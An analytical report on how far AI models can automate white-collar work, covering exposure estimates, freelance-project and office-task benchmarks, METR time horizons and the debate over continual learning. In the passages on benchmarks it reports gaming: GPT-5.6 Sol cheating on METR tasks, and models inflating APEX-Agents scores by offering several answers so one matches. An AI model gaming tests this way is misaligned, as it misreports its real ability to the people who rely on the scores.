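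The study compares this with a "visible" tip of 2.2%, or $211 billion. The 2.2% is the same kind of technical estimate, restricted to about 1.9 million workers in technology jobs, where Chopra and colleagues say adoption is concentrated. The comparison therefore shows only that AI could do more work outside technology jobs than inside them. It doesn't show that firms use only a fifth of what AI can do, because the 2.2% doesn't measure use.

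They compared their technology-job index with how much people in each state used Anthropic's Claude. When they sorted states into three groups by each measure, 69% of states fell into the same group both times. That gives some support to the 2.2% figure but doesn't test the 11.7% figure, which also covers administrative, financial and professional work.

Anthropic compared potential with use more directly in March 2026. Its measure, "observed exposure", starts with the tasks that Eloundou rated as exposed and counts those that appear often enough in data on how people use Claude at work. A task gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if a person works on it with Claude. Each task is then weighted by the time workers spend on it.

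Computer and mathematical occupations have a theoretical score of 94% and an observed score of 33%. Office and administrative jobs have a theoretical score of 90%. Among individual occupations, computer programmers have the highest observed score, at 75%, and data-entry workers score 67%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have an observed score of zero.

The 94% and the 33% aren't on the same scale. If people used Claude for every exposed task in computing but always worked alongside it, the observed score would be only 47%. The score also leaves out work that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini. Both facts make the gap look larger than it is. But a task counts as covered even when only some of the people who do it use Claude, so Claude's actual share of computing work could be much smaller than 33%.

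Anthropic also compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among workers with no exposure, and found no clear difference in the trends since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The method could have detected a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a white-collar recession but could have missed a smaller effect.

AI may have reduced hiring of young people. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI was on average 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. The drop was barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 had no similar drop. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to college. Anthropic first published the hiring chart with its two labels reversed and corrected it on 8 March, TechInformed reported.

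Observed exposure is weakly correlated with official employment forecasts. For each 10-point increase in an occupation's observed exposure, the BLS's forecast of its employment growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower. Eloundou's ratings alone show no such correlation. Knowing which tasks people already give to AI may therefore be more informative than knowing which ones a rater thought possible, although the BLS figures are only predictions.

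### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Estimate | Result | Share of | What makes work count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, model alone | 15% | US tasks | Half the time or less, at equal quality |
| Eloundou and colleagues, with added software | 47 to 56% | US tasks | The same, with software that raters could imagine |
| Yee and colleagues | 57%, or 44% without robots | US work hours | Some technology has shown the required ability, even if only in a laboratory |
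| Chopra and colleagues | 11.7% | US wages | An existing AI tool matches the skill |
| Anthropic, theoretical | 94% | Tasks in computer and mathematical jobs | The 2023 ratings |
| Anthropic, observed | 33% | Tasks in computer and mathematical jobs | Enough use of Claude at work, with half weight for joint work |

The estimates differ partly because the studies cover different things. Anthropic's 94% covers one group of office jobs, whereas the average beta for all tasks in the economy was 31 to 35%. Excluding robots lowers McKinsey's figure to 44%, which is still almost four times the Iceberg estimate.

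The rest of that gap probably comes from different standards of proof. Yee and her co-authors ask whether any technology has shown an ability, while Chopra's team ask whether someone has already turned it into a tool. The first standard therefore also counts products that nobody has built yet, and some that may turn out not to work well enough to sell. Wages don't explain this part of the gap, because Eloundou's team found that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed, so weighting by wages should raise an estimate.

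Even the Iceberg standard is loose in one respect, because Chopra's team assume that a skill demonstrated in one occupation carries over to others. They say this makes their figure an upper bound, but elsewhere they call the figure conservative because they count tools already in use rather than the best results of frontier models. The figure could be too high or too low, and nobody has measured how well the tools perform across all those jobs.

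### Why a task goes unused

People who think deployment is the bottleneck see the gap between what models could do and what they are used for as unused ability. This is clearly right for some tasks. The 2023 ratings list authorising drug refills and sending prescription details to pharmacies as a fully exposed task, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. A model could surely help with the paperwork. The law and the pharmacy's software are more likely obstacles than the model's ability, and better deployment could partly overcome them.

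For other tasks, the original rating may have been too high. Suppose the clerk needs ten minutes to match a difficult invoice by hand. A model does it in one minute, and the clerk spends three minutes checking the result and redoes the work whenever it is wrong. If the model is wrong one time in twenty, the task takes four and a half minutes on average and passes the half-time test. If it is wrong one time in five, the average rises to six minutes and the task fails. Eloundou's rule requires equal quality, but the raters judged the error rate without measuring it.

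Even if a model gets only one invoice in twenty wrong, someone has to check them all, so an employer has good reason to keep a clerk on the task. An occupation can therefore score above 80% on exposure and still need nearly all of its workers, at least until error rates fall or firms find a cheaper way to check.

Anthropic says use falls short because of both the models' limits and legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checking, but it doesn't estimate how much each contributes. It reports that 97% of the Claude use it observed was on tasks that Eloundou's team had rated as at least partly exposed. This supports the ratings for tasks people already use AI for, but doesn't show whether they are right for other tasks.

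People in computing jobs tend to have easy access to AI tools and the skill to set them up, so if access were the only obstacle, use in these jobs should be close to the theoretical score. Programmers come fairly close at 75%, even though joint work is given only half weight. But the average for all computing jobs is 33%, so the others must score far lower. Models may be less capable outside coding, or there may be fewer good products for those jobs.

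OpenAI kept releasing better models during the first half of 2026, so the growth in use over that period can't show whether firms had been slow to adopt AI or the models had been too weak. A more direct test is to give a model a whole project, with all the files and software it needs, and have professionals judge the result.

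## Whether models can finish whole projects to a professional standard

A homeowner who commissions a bathroom redesign needs a floor plan, a 3D model and pictures that all show the same room. If the pictures put the window in the wrong wall, somebody has to redo them, even if the floor plan is good. So a model can do well on most of a project's tasks and still rarely produce something a client would accept.

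### How small errors add up

If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of a faultless project is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps. At 98% per step, that gives the earlier figure of 67% for twenty steps, and only 13% for a hundred. To complete twenty steps without a mistake 95% of the time, the agent would need to succeed 99.7% of the time on each step.

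Checking the work after each step improves these figures a lot. If the check catches half the mistakes and the agent repairs them, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 1%, and the twenty-step project succeeds 82% of the time. If it catches nine mistakes in ten, the success rate rises to 96%.

Starting again can also help. Two independent attempts at the twenty-step project both fail only 11% of the time. But someone has to recognise the good attempt. Programmers often have automatic tests for this, but the accounts clerk usually doesn't. To find out which of two answers about a short delivery is right, the clerk may have to phone the warehouse and so do the work the model was meant to do.

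Real errors aren't independent, either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes repeated runs of GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could therefore raise its success rate to about two-thirds, but not much further.

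In another respect the formula is too pessimistic, because an agent can notice at step twelve that step four was wrong and go back. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, attributes agents' growing ability to finish long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes. The number of steps also varies between models. On one set of office tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

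### 240 freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is the most direct test of whether AI can deliver finished work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from jobs that professionals had already done. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 per sample. With some projects added from elsewhere, the final set contained 240 projects (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025).

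Each project includes the brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The projects took over 6,000 hours in total and cost about $144,000, an average of $600 each. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours.

An agent receives the brief and the files and must return the finished product. Three people compare it with the professional's version, and the majority decides whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. Judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost everything fails, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to decline as AI work improves. A draft that a professional could fix in an hour still counts as a failure.

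The projects include architectural plans, 3D models, videos, sound editing, graphic design, data analysis and web applications. Mazeika's team left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, which may be hard for AI. They also left out back-end programming, where AI is strong, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a browser. The RLI could therefore be harder or easier than remote work in general, and it provides little evidence about how well AI handles tasks like matching invoices.

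In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, which amounts to about six projects. Those projects were worth less than average, with combined fees of $1,720, or 1.2% of the total. Of the deliverables that the team analysed across all the agents, 46% were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. Some videos were eight seconds long instead of the required eight minutes.

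By July 2026 the best rate had risen more than sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) had reported 16.1% for Fable 5, based on only 218 of the 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could not at first judge the other 22 because the US government had restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

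The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also gives 15.8%, which would match 38 successes in 240 projects. With so few successes, chance could move the figure by four or five percentage points either way, but it is very unlikely to explain a rise from six successes to 38.

These results predate GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which would probably score higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, reports scores of 50.0% for Astra and 35.8% for Fable 5 on the company's internal design tasks. OpenAI doesn't say what the tasks are, so readers can't convert those scores into an automation rate.

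### Critics, budgets and an overgenerous judge

For the July runs, the Center put each model in its developer's coding agent, Claude Code or Codex, and added a tool for operating a screen and mouse. The agents worked on a Linux computer with more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours per project.

The Center also added a worker-critic loop because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. One agent does the work, and another reviews it as a demanding client would, by opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the result with the brief. The worker then revises until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out.

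The Center capped spending at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 on every project, each attempt would save a client about $95 on average (15.8% of $600), so the client would lose money. The true cost was lower, because the Center set the caps so that most projects would finish below them. But it still matters whether a client can tell in advance which projects suit the model.

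Someone also has to judge the results. Human evaluators in the original study took 11 minutes per project on average, and they had a professional's version beside them, which a real client wouldn't have. The Center tried to replace them with an automated judge, an agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. It tuned the judge on earlier models' projects, 3.3% of which people had passed. On newer models, the judge passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's when people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.33%. It ranked the models in almost the right order, but a firm that used it to approve work would have sent clients more bad jobs than good ones.

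For a bathroom redesign, for example, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture that it had made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. To discover this, a judge has to open the model in 3D software, which agents are still bad at using. The critic in the worker-critic loop probably has the same weakness, so it is likely to miss some of the mistakes that the worker misses.

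### Whether longer work is harder

On the RLI, the success rate was flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. If errors simply accumulated, it would have fallen. Models still failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. This suggests that many failures happen because models lack a particular ability, such as checking a moving image or hearing a wrong note, and not because a project has many steps.

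METR's *time horizon* relies on the opposite pattern. METR times human experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log T))

Here T is the time the human needed, and *b* is negative if longer tasks are harder. The 50% time horizon is the value of T at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can work.

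Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days. It also gives a corrected horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

Cheating makes the newest results even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. According to R&D World, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the runs in which it cheated as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. By October, the newer frontier models had no published time horizon.

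A time horizon of eight hours does not mean that a model can do a day of anyone's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and most are scored automatically, and the human experts who attempt them have as little background as a new hire. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI automation arrives suddenly or gradually. If success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, as in METR's results, each better model moves a band of tasks from almost certain failure to almost certain success. This is the paper's "crashing wave". If the decline is gradual, better models raise success rates a little on nearly all tasks, which is the "rising tide".

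The study drew on thousands of tasks from the O\*NET database, choosing those where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. More than 40 models attempted them, and people with experience of the relevant job gave the answers over 17,000 ratings on a nine-point scale. A rating of seven or more meant a manager would find the answer at least minimally sufficient without edits.

The curve was surprisingly flat. With T in minutes and logarithms to base 10, *a* was 1.09 and *b* was −0.31, which gives success rates of 75% for one-minute tasks, 63% for one-hour tasks and 56% for ten-hour tasks. If a ten-hour task required success on ten independent one-hour tasks, the rate would be about 1%. The 50% horizon on this curve is about 55 hours, even though the models fail more than a third of one-hour tasks.

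Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Frontier models' success rate on three- to four-hour tasks rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate that if this pace continues, which they call a fast scenario, models will do most text tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 80 to 95% of the time by 2029.

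These were written answers to set tasks, without the drawings and working files that an RLI client expects. Raters may also have missed errors, especially in answers that would take a person days to write. The slope differed between occupations, so software could still have a steep curve while most office writing has a flat one. Where the curve is flat, models would become reliable enough to go unchecked on only a few tasks, so firms would have to keep checking many kinds of work for years.

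### Office work, with and without the files to hand

GDPval, a test that OpenAI designed, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, explains that experts devised the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's output with a human's. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro did at least as well as the human on 74% of tasks. The best RLI score that month was 4%, so performance depended heavily on the kind of work.

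Later scores are higher but less certain. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written training data, compared models' results on the public GDPval tasks with those on new tasks in the same style. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on the new ones, and Fable 5 scored 78.6% and 65.3%. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tasks, or Mercor's new tasks may be harder.

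In GDPval, the model can get everything it needs from attachments or web search, so its failures are hard to blame on poor integration. But GDPval doesn't test whether the model could find the right files in a firm's own systems.

Mercor's APEX-Agents also tests this. *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes how bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days building each of 33 simulated projects, full of documents and messages. They then wrote 480 tasks that each take a professional about two hours. An AI grader checks each answer against a list of criteria, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them.

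Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score at launch, 24.0%, according to *APEX-Agents* (2026). Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told TechCrunch that the main difficulty was finding information across several applications.

By July, models were inflating their scores by offering several answers so that one would match. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mercor revised the test to give no credit for this. Mercor also cut the number of tasks to 240 and made them clearer, which raised scores overall. Fable 5.1 led the new version in September with 68.6%, and Mercor has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%.

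| Test | Average human time | Who judges | Early best score | Newest score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | People, against a professional's work | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
| GDPval | 7 hours | People, against a professional's work | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 85.6% on public tasks, 62.9% on new ones (Opus 5, later in 2026) |
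| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | An AI, against a list of criteria | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 82.4% on the revised test (Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026) |

Bennett and colleagues also gave each model four attempts at every task. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, solving 56.3% of the tasks all four times. If a model with a 68.6% success rate failed at random, it would solve only 22% of tasks all four times. Astra's failures must therefore cluster on particular tasks, so an employer could learn which work to give it.

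Some failures on APEX-Agents look like integration problems. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the simulated emails and messages in only about 15% of runs, though their instructions said that useful information might be there. Both did much better when they searched, and Kimi K3's success rate on a task was 29.7 points higher. A scaffold that made the model search the mailbox before answering would be easy to build. But a better model might not need the reminder, and Gemini 3.8 Flash searched in 93% of runs.

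### Three tasks from one job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how one of its writers tried to hand three real tasks over to AI in February 2026. The writer spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and all three attempts failed.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but it lacked some features and many of its predictions were badly wrong.

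Claude Opus 4.5 then had to write an article from supplied survey data. The writer gave it about forty comments over two rounds of feedback and still preferred to start from scratch.

The last task, copying a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and the newsletter service Substack, takes a person about two hours of tedious work. Claude struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas, an AI web browser, managed to copy the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes.

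The writer gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of doing each task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029, depending on the task. Computer use and coding have improved a lot since February, so the failures are probably out of date.

The experiment is weak evidence about full integration, because the writer deliberately made only a modest effort. A firm that published every week could have a programmer connect the two systems, so that no agent had to click through menus. That wouldn't fix the article's faults, which included unsupported claims and stiff prose, although a scaffold could have given the model more information about the writer's preferences.

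The writer also expects that once AI can do these tasks, the job will change to include others AI can't do. If Claude wrote better podcast questions, for instance, staff would put more effort into asking good follow-ups during the recording.

### Better models or better scaffolds

About five in six RLI projects still fail, even when models have professional software, a critic and a day to work. This suggests that models lack some necessary abilities. But scores rose while the scaffolds were improving, so some of the earlier failures may have come from poor integration.

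The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 comes closest to isolating the effect of the model. Both ran in Claude Code with the same applications and the same kind of critic, and Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects. It had a larger budget, but mainly because its tokens cost more. Most of the gain probably came from the model, so deployment alone would not have given users of Opus 4.8 the same results.

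There is less evidence about the effect of the scaffold. GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a screen, a difference of only two projects. Brand and Burnham note that the earliest runs had a one-hour limit and lacked much of the software the jobs required. These were serious handicaps, but Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the team fixed them. The Center says its worker-critic loop improves results, but it gives no scores without the loop. To separate the effect of better models from that of better scaffolds, it would have to run old and new models in both the old and the new scaffolds.

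A scaffold can matter a great deal in other settings. Buntz reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026) that the model's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games came from an adapted scaffold, with no change to the model itself. This is strong evidence that a model can be more capable than its results in a standard set-up suggest, though the games aren't paid work.

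The case that models lack the necessary ability is therefore strongest for multimedia projects, where an agent has to see, hear and operate specialised software to check its own work. Poor integration is probably the bigger obstacle in office work, where models already do well once they have the right documents.

Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores wouldn't show that AI could replace whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. In the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents, the model gets one set of instructions and submits one result, so none of them tests whether it improves as it does more projects for the same client.

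## Learning on the job, the ability critics say is missing

A new accounts clerk makes more mistakes in the first week than in the sixth month. By then the clerk has learned how each supplier lays out its invoices, which foreman answers emails and which discrepancies the manager wants to hear about. This lasting improvement from experience on the job is called *continual learning*. A language model's weights stay the same however many invoices it processes, and some critics think this is the main reason firms can't use models as employees.

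### Patel's argument

The best-known of these critics is Dwarkesh Patel. Bricken and Douglas had predicted on his podcast that AI would automate office work even if progress stalled, and Patel (2025) soon explained why he disagreed in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He argued that people are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. A model's abilities stay as they were on release. Users can rewrite its instructions, but it can't absorb broad feedback as a human editor would, and it loses whatever it picks up during a session when the session ends. So even well-managed firms struggle to get humanlike labour out of models.

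Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy up automatic transcripts, choose clips to post and help draft essays. He rated the models "5/10" at these short, purely verbal tasks, and still hired a person to do the transcripts. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad. Its suggestions improved after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, but the improvement was lost by the next session.

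He compares this to learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. No child would learn to play if the teacher sent each pupil away at the first mistake and gave written notes to the next pupil, however good the notes became.

Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He thought that collecting more training data would barely change this, so he rejects the new-data version of the claim as well as the fixed-weights version. His estimate is a personal judgement about the models of mid-2025, not a calculation, and it is compatible with a large economic effect. By Davidson's rough figures, automating a fifth of all cognitive work over a decade would add about as much to growth as the computer boom did. Automation that eliminated close to 25% of white-collar jobs might add nearly as much, provided the displaced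 workers found other work.

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* added an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. He pointed out that a supply chain of firms builds environments where models practice using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. This spending would be pointless if models were about to start learning at work, so he inferred that the companies don't expect that soon.

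That doesn't quite follow, because even if a model could learn at work, teaching a common skill once and copying it to every user would be cheaper. Patel accepts this for browser use, but replies that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her a model could easily be trained to do this. But the training would have to suit the way her laboratory prepares its slides, and the next small task would need its own training. Patel thinks setting up all this training would cost more than it saved.

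### What permanent learning would require

A model stores information in two places. Its weights hold what it learned in training, in highly compressed form. During a session, it keeps a detailed working record of what it has read, which engineers call the KV cache. Models learn quickly from this record, as Patel found when one rewritten paragraph improved the model's next suggestion. But what they learn this way doesn't carry over to the weights.

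The Dwarkesh Podcast's June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* compares how much the model Llama 3 70B stores per token in its cache, which holds the record of a session, and in its weights. The cache grows by 320 kilobytes with every token, so it would take up more memory than the model itself after about 430,000 tokens. The weights hold only about 0.075 bits for each token of training data, roughly 35 million times less than the cache does.

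On-policy self-distillation is one way to move a lesson into a model's weights. Suppose a model has spent a week on the wholesaler's invoices and still has all of that work in its context. Engineers use this model as the teacher and the same model without the context as the student. Training shifts the student's predictions, token by token, towards the teacher's. The student doesn't have to memorise the week's emails, and nobody has to define a score for success. But the method can pass on only what the teacher learned correctly during the session.

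Training a model also takes far more examples than teaching a person, and one job supplies few. The coding tool Cursor does update a model from live use, but that model learns only which suggested edits programmers accept, and it learns this from more than 400 million requests a day. An accounts office, by comparison, might settle a few hundred disputes a year.

New training can also erase old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the AI company Baseten, described it in a discussion that Patel hosted in September 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, he said that both ordinary fine-tuning and on-policy distillation run into it after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves more old abilities but adds little new knowledge. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement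 learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has a stake in this claim because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

Even if the training worked, somebody would have to run a separate model for each firm. Chips are efficient only when many requests use the same weights at once. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run efficiently. Serving a single user with personal weights might take a hundred times as much computing power per request. A large bank could keep its own version busy, but the wholesaler couldn't, so it would need a cheaper arrangement, such as a small set of extra weights added to a shared model.

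### Four substitutes

An employer doesn't need a model to learn as people do if another approach produces the same work. The most direct alternative is a context long enough that the session never has to end. If six months of invoices and corrections fitted into the text a model can read at once, quick learning within the session might be enough. Current limits are around a million tokens, which a single hour of video can fill. Models also tend to get worse as the context fills up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than it later has to handle. Compressing the cache reduces memory use but discards detail.

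The second substitute is written memory. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on LessWrong, calls this "prosaic continual learning". When a model finishes a task, it writes a few short notes that every later session will load, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German", and longer documentation that later sessions can look up. The essay gives the example of a model with a million-token context that needs half of it for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes for each, the other half fills up after 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space lasts 500 days. By then, a better model will probably be available to inherit the notes and shorten them.

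Writing good notes is difficult because the model has to identify what information a fresh copy would lack. Patel found that Claude Code often undid an improvement they had made together because its summary had left out the reason for it. Models can also misuse notes, as Kimi K2.5 did by bringing up irrelevant ones. *When Memories Get Good* proposes training for this directly. One copy of a model would do a task and write notes, and other copies would then attempt similar and unrelated tasks with those notes. The first copy would be rewarded for how well the others did, with a penalty for the length of its notes. The essay only sketches this method and doesn't test it, but the method needs no new kind of learning.

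Retrieval, the third substitute, lets an agent search the company's own records. It can cover years of emails at little cost because the agent reads only what the search returns. But the agent has to decide to search, which two of the models in the APEX-Agents tests rarely did. A search also won't find the freight habit that the clerk has never written down, though the agent might infer it if it compares old invoices with payments.

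The fourth approach, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a firm's data. Hundreds of examples can teach it things that are hard to put into words, such as an editor's taste. Developers can also fine-tune in layers. A legal-software company could train a general model on legal work and then on one country's law, and a large law firm could train that version on its own documents. The shared layers would have plenty of data, but the last layer, which has to capture what is particular to the firm, would have the least. The firm would also have to repeat its training whenever it switched to a new model.

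### Replies to Patel

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded to Patel's June 2025 essay. He thinks AI would still transform the economy even if models stayed at roughly their level at the time and never gained continual learning. He also thinks Patel's tools were bad largely because Patel had put so little into them. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could start every session with a curated set of them. If Claude Code keeps undoing an improvement, a comment in the code could explain why the improvement is there.

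Mowshowitz points out that employers invest far more than a hundred hours in people, and that many employees take years to become worth what they are paid. Few firms invest as much in an AI system while the next model may make it obsolete. If progress stopped, firms would no longer have that reason to wait, and they would find better methods and copy them from one another. This is a good answer to Patel, who assumes in his estimate that progress has stopped but bases it on what one user managed while progress was still rapid. The argument doesn't show how much the extra investment would achieve.

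The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agreed with more of Patel's case. Like Patel, he doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. But he thought that some fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet packaged this as an easy product. He said that something other than learning held models back on most useful tasks. In programming, for instance, they were often confused or poor at working as agents. Models have improved a lot at such work since then, so missing experience may now account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

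Greenblatt also denied that human learning is different in kind from that of models. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he regards both as differences of degree. Even so, if models need far more examples than people do, an accounts office may not produce enough data for them to learn from.

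Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, offered another reply in a comment on Patel's December essay. Thousands of copies of a model could pool what they learn. If a model needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, ten thousand copies together could gather it in a tenth of the time a person would take. Pooling would work well for matching invoices, which thousands of firms do in similar ways, but it wouldn't help with one supplier's freight habit, which only the wholesaler's copy sees.

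Much therefore depends on what employees learn in their first six months. The freight habit is a fact that one line in a file can record. Many firms need invoices matched, so a developer can train that skill once for all of them. The substitutes for learning on the job are weakest for skills that are both specific to one workplace and hard to describe, such as knowing which moment of a three-hour interview Patel's audience will enjoy. Mowshowitz suspects that most hours of white-collar work aren't like that, and that Patel's job is unusually hard to automate. Patel thinks every job requires this kind of judgement, but neither of them has measured how much work depends on it.

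### The evidence from 2026

Patel's own podcast provides a small test. According to the notes to Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, his team now uses an agent called Grok Bot. It reads the transcript of each rough cut, suggests edits using a file of his preferences, and sends him the clips it rates highest. So written memory now helps with a task where models disappointed him in 2025. However, the passage is a paid advertisement, and Patel still reviews the agent's choices.

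There is better evidence that memory helps within a single run, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Wang (2026) notes in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that an agent can also improve over longer periods without a new model, for instance by learning to choose the right tool or to check that a task is finished. Cursor updates the model itself. 张 reports that the company tests an updated version of its Composer model every five hours and releases it if it scores better. All Cursor's users share that model, so this is evidence of learning pooled across users, not of an agent getting to know one employer.

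A convincing test would put an agent into one job for six months and keep the model fixed. Suppose the wholesaler's staff have to correct 12 of every 100 decisions it makes in the first month. If they correct only three by the sixth month, while an identical agent without the notes and records still needs 12 corrections on the same invoices, then the notes and records have worked as a substitute for learning. Comparing the agent with a new clerk doing the same work would show whether three is good enough. The test should include disputes that no note covers, since a good clerk also gets better at those, and it should count the time people spend maintaining the notes. If the agent improved for a few weeks and then levelled off while the clerk kept getting better, Patel would be right about that job. Few such results have been published. Most of the evidence covers single tasks, or products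 whose models changed during the trial.

Patel has changed his forecast more than his view of today's models. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build AGI. Kokotajlo replied that they would only have to speed up ordinary research. Since then AI has solved a series of famous mathematical problems, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects automated AI research to produce superintelligence by 2030. But later, in November 2026, he said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that models are still less productive because of the learning abilities they lack. He said GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but "can't be my video editor".

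That is a plausible description of the models on sale, and it is a reason against using them as direct replacements for experienced staff. It matters less if firms change the job. The commentator Rohit, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, asked whether economic transformation needs humanlike labour or only a workflow that suits the labour that models can provide. If the wholesaler requires every supplier to list freight in the same field of an electronic invoice, neither a clerk nor a model has to learn each supplier's habits.

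## What firms gain by redesigning work around a model

If slow deployment is what holds AI back, a firm that reorganises its work around a model should gain much more than one that only gives its staff logins to the same model. In autumn 2025 three researchers tested this prediction in a randomised experiment on startups. The evidence for larger firms is less direct.

### The parts of integration and what they cost

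Few firms publish what they spend on each part of integration, but the wholesaler's invoice processing illustrates the costs. Programmers have to write software that connects the model to the mailbox, the delivery notes and the accounting system, and repair it whenever one of those systems changes. This costs about the same for 500 invoices a month as for 5,000. Suppose the connections cost $40,000 to build and $10,000 a year to maintain, excluding the model's fees. If the model saves half of one clerk's time, worth $25,000 a year, the wholesaler recovers the building cost in almost three years. If it saves two clerks' time, worth $100,000 a year, that takes about five months. A project that saves little labor can therefore lose money even when one that saves more with the same model would be profitable.

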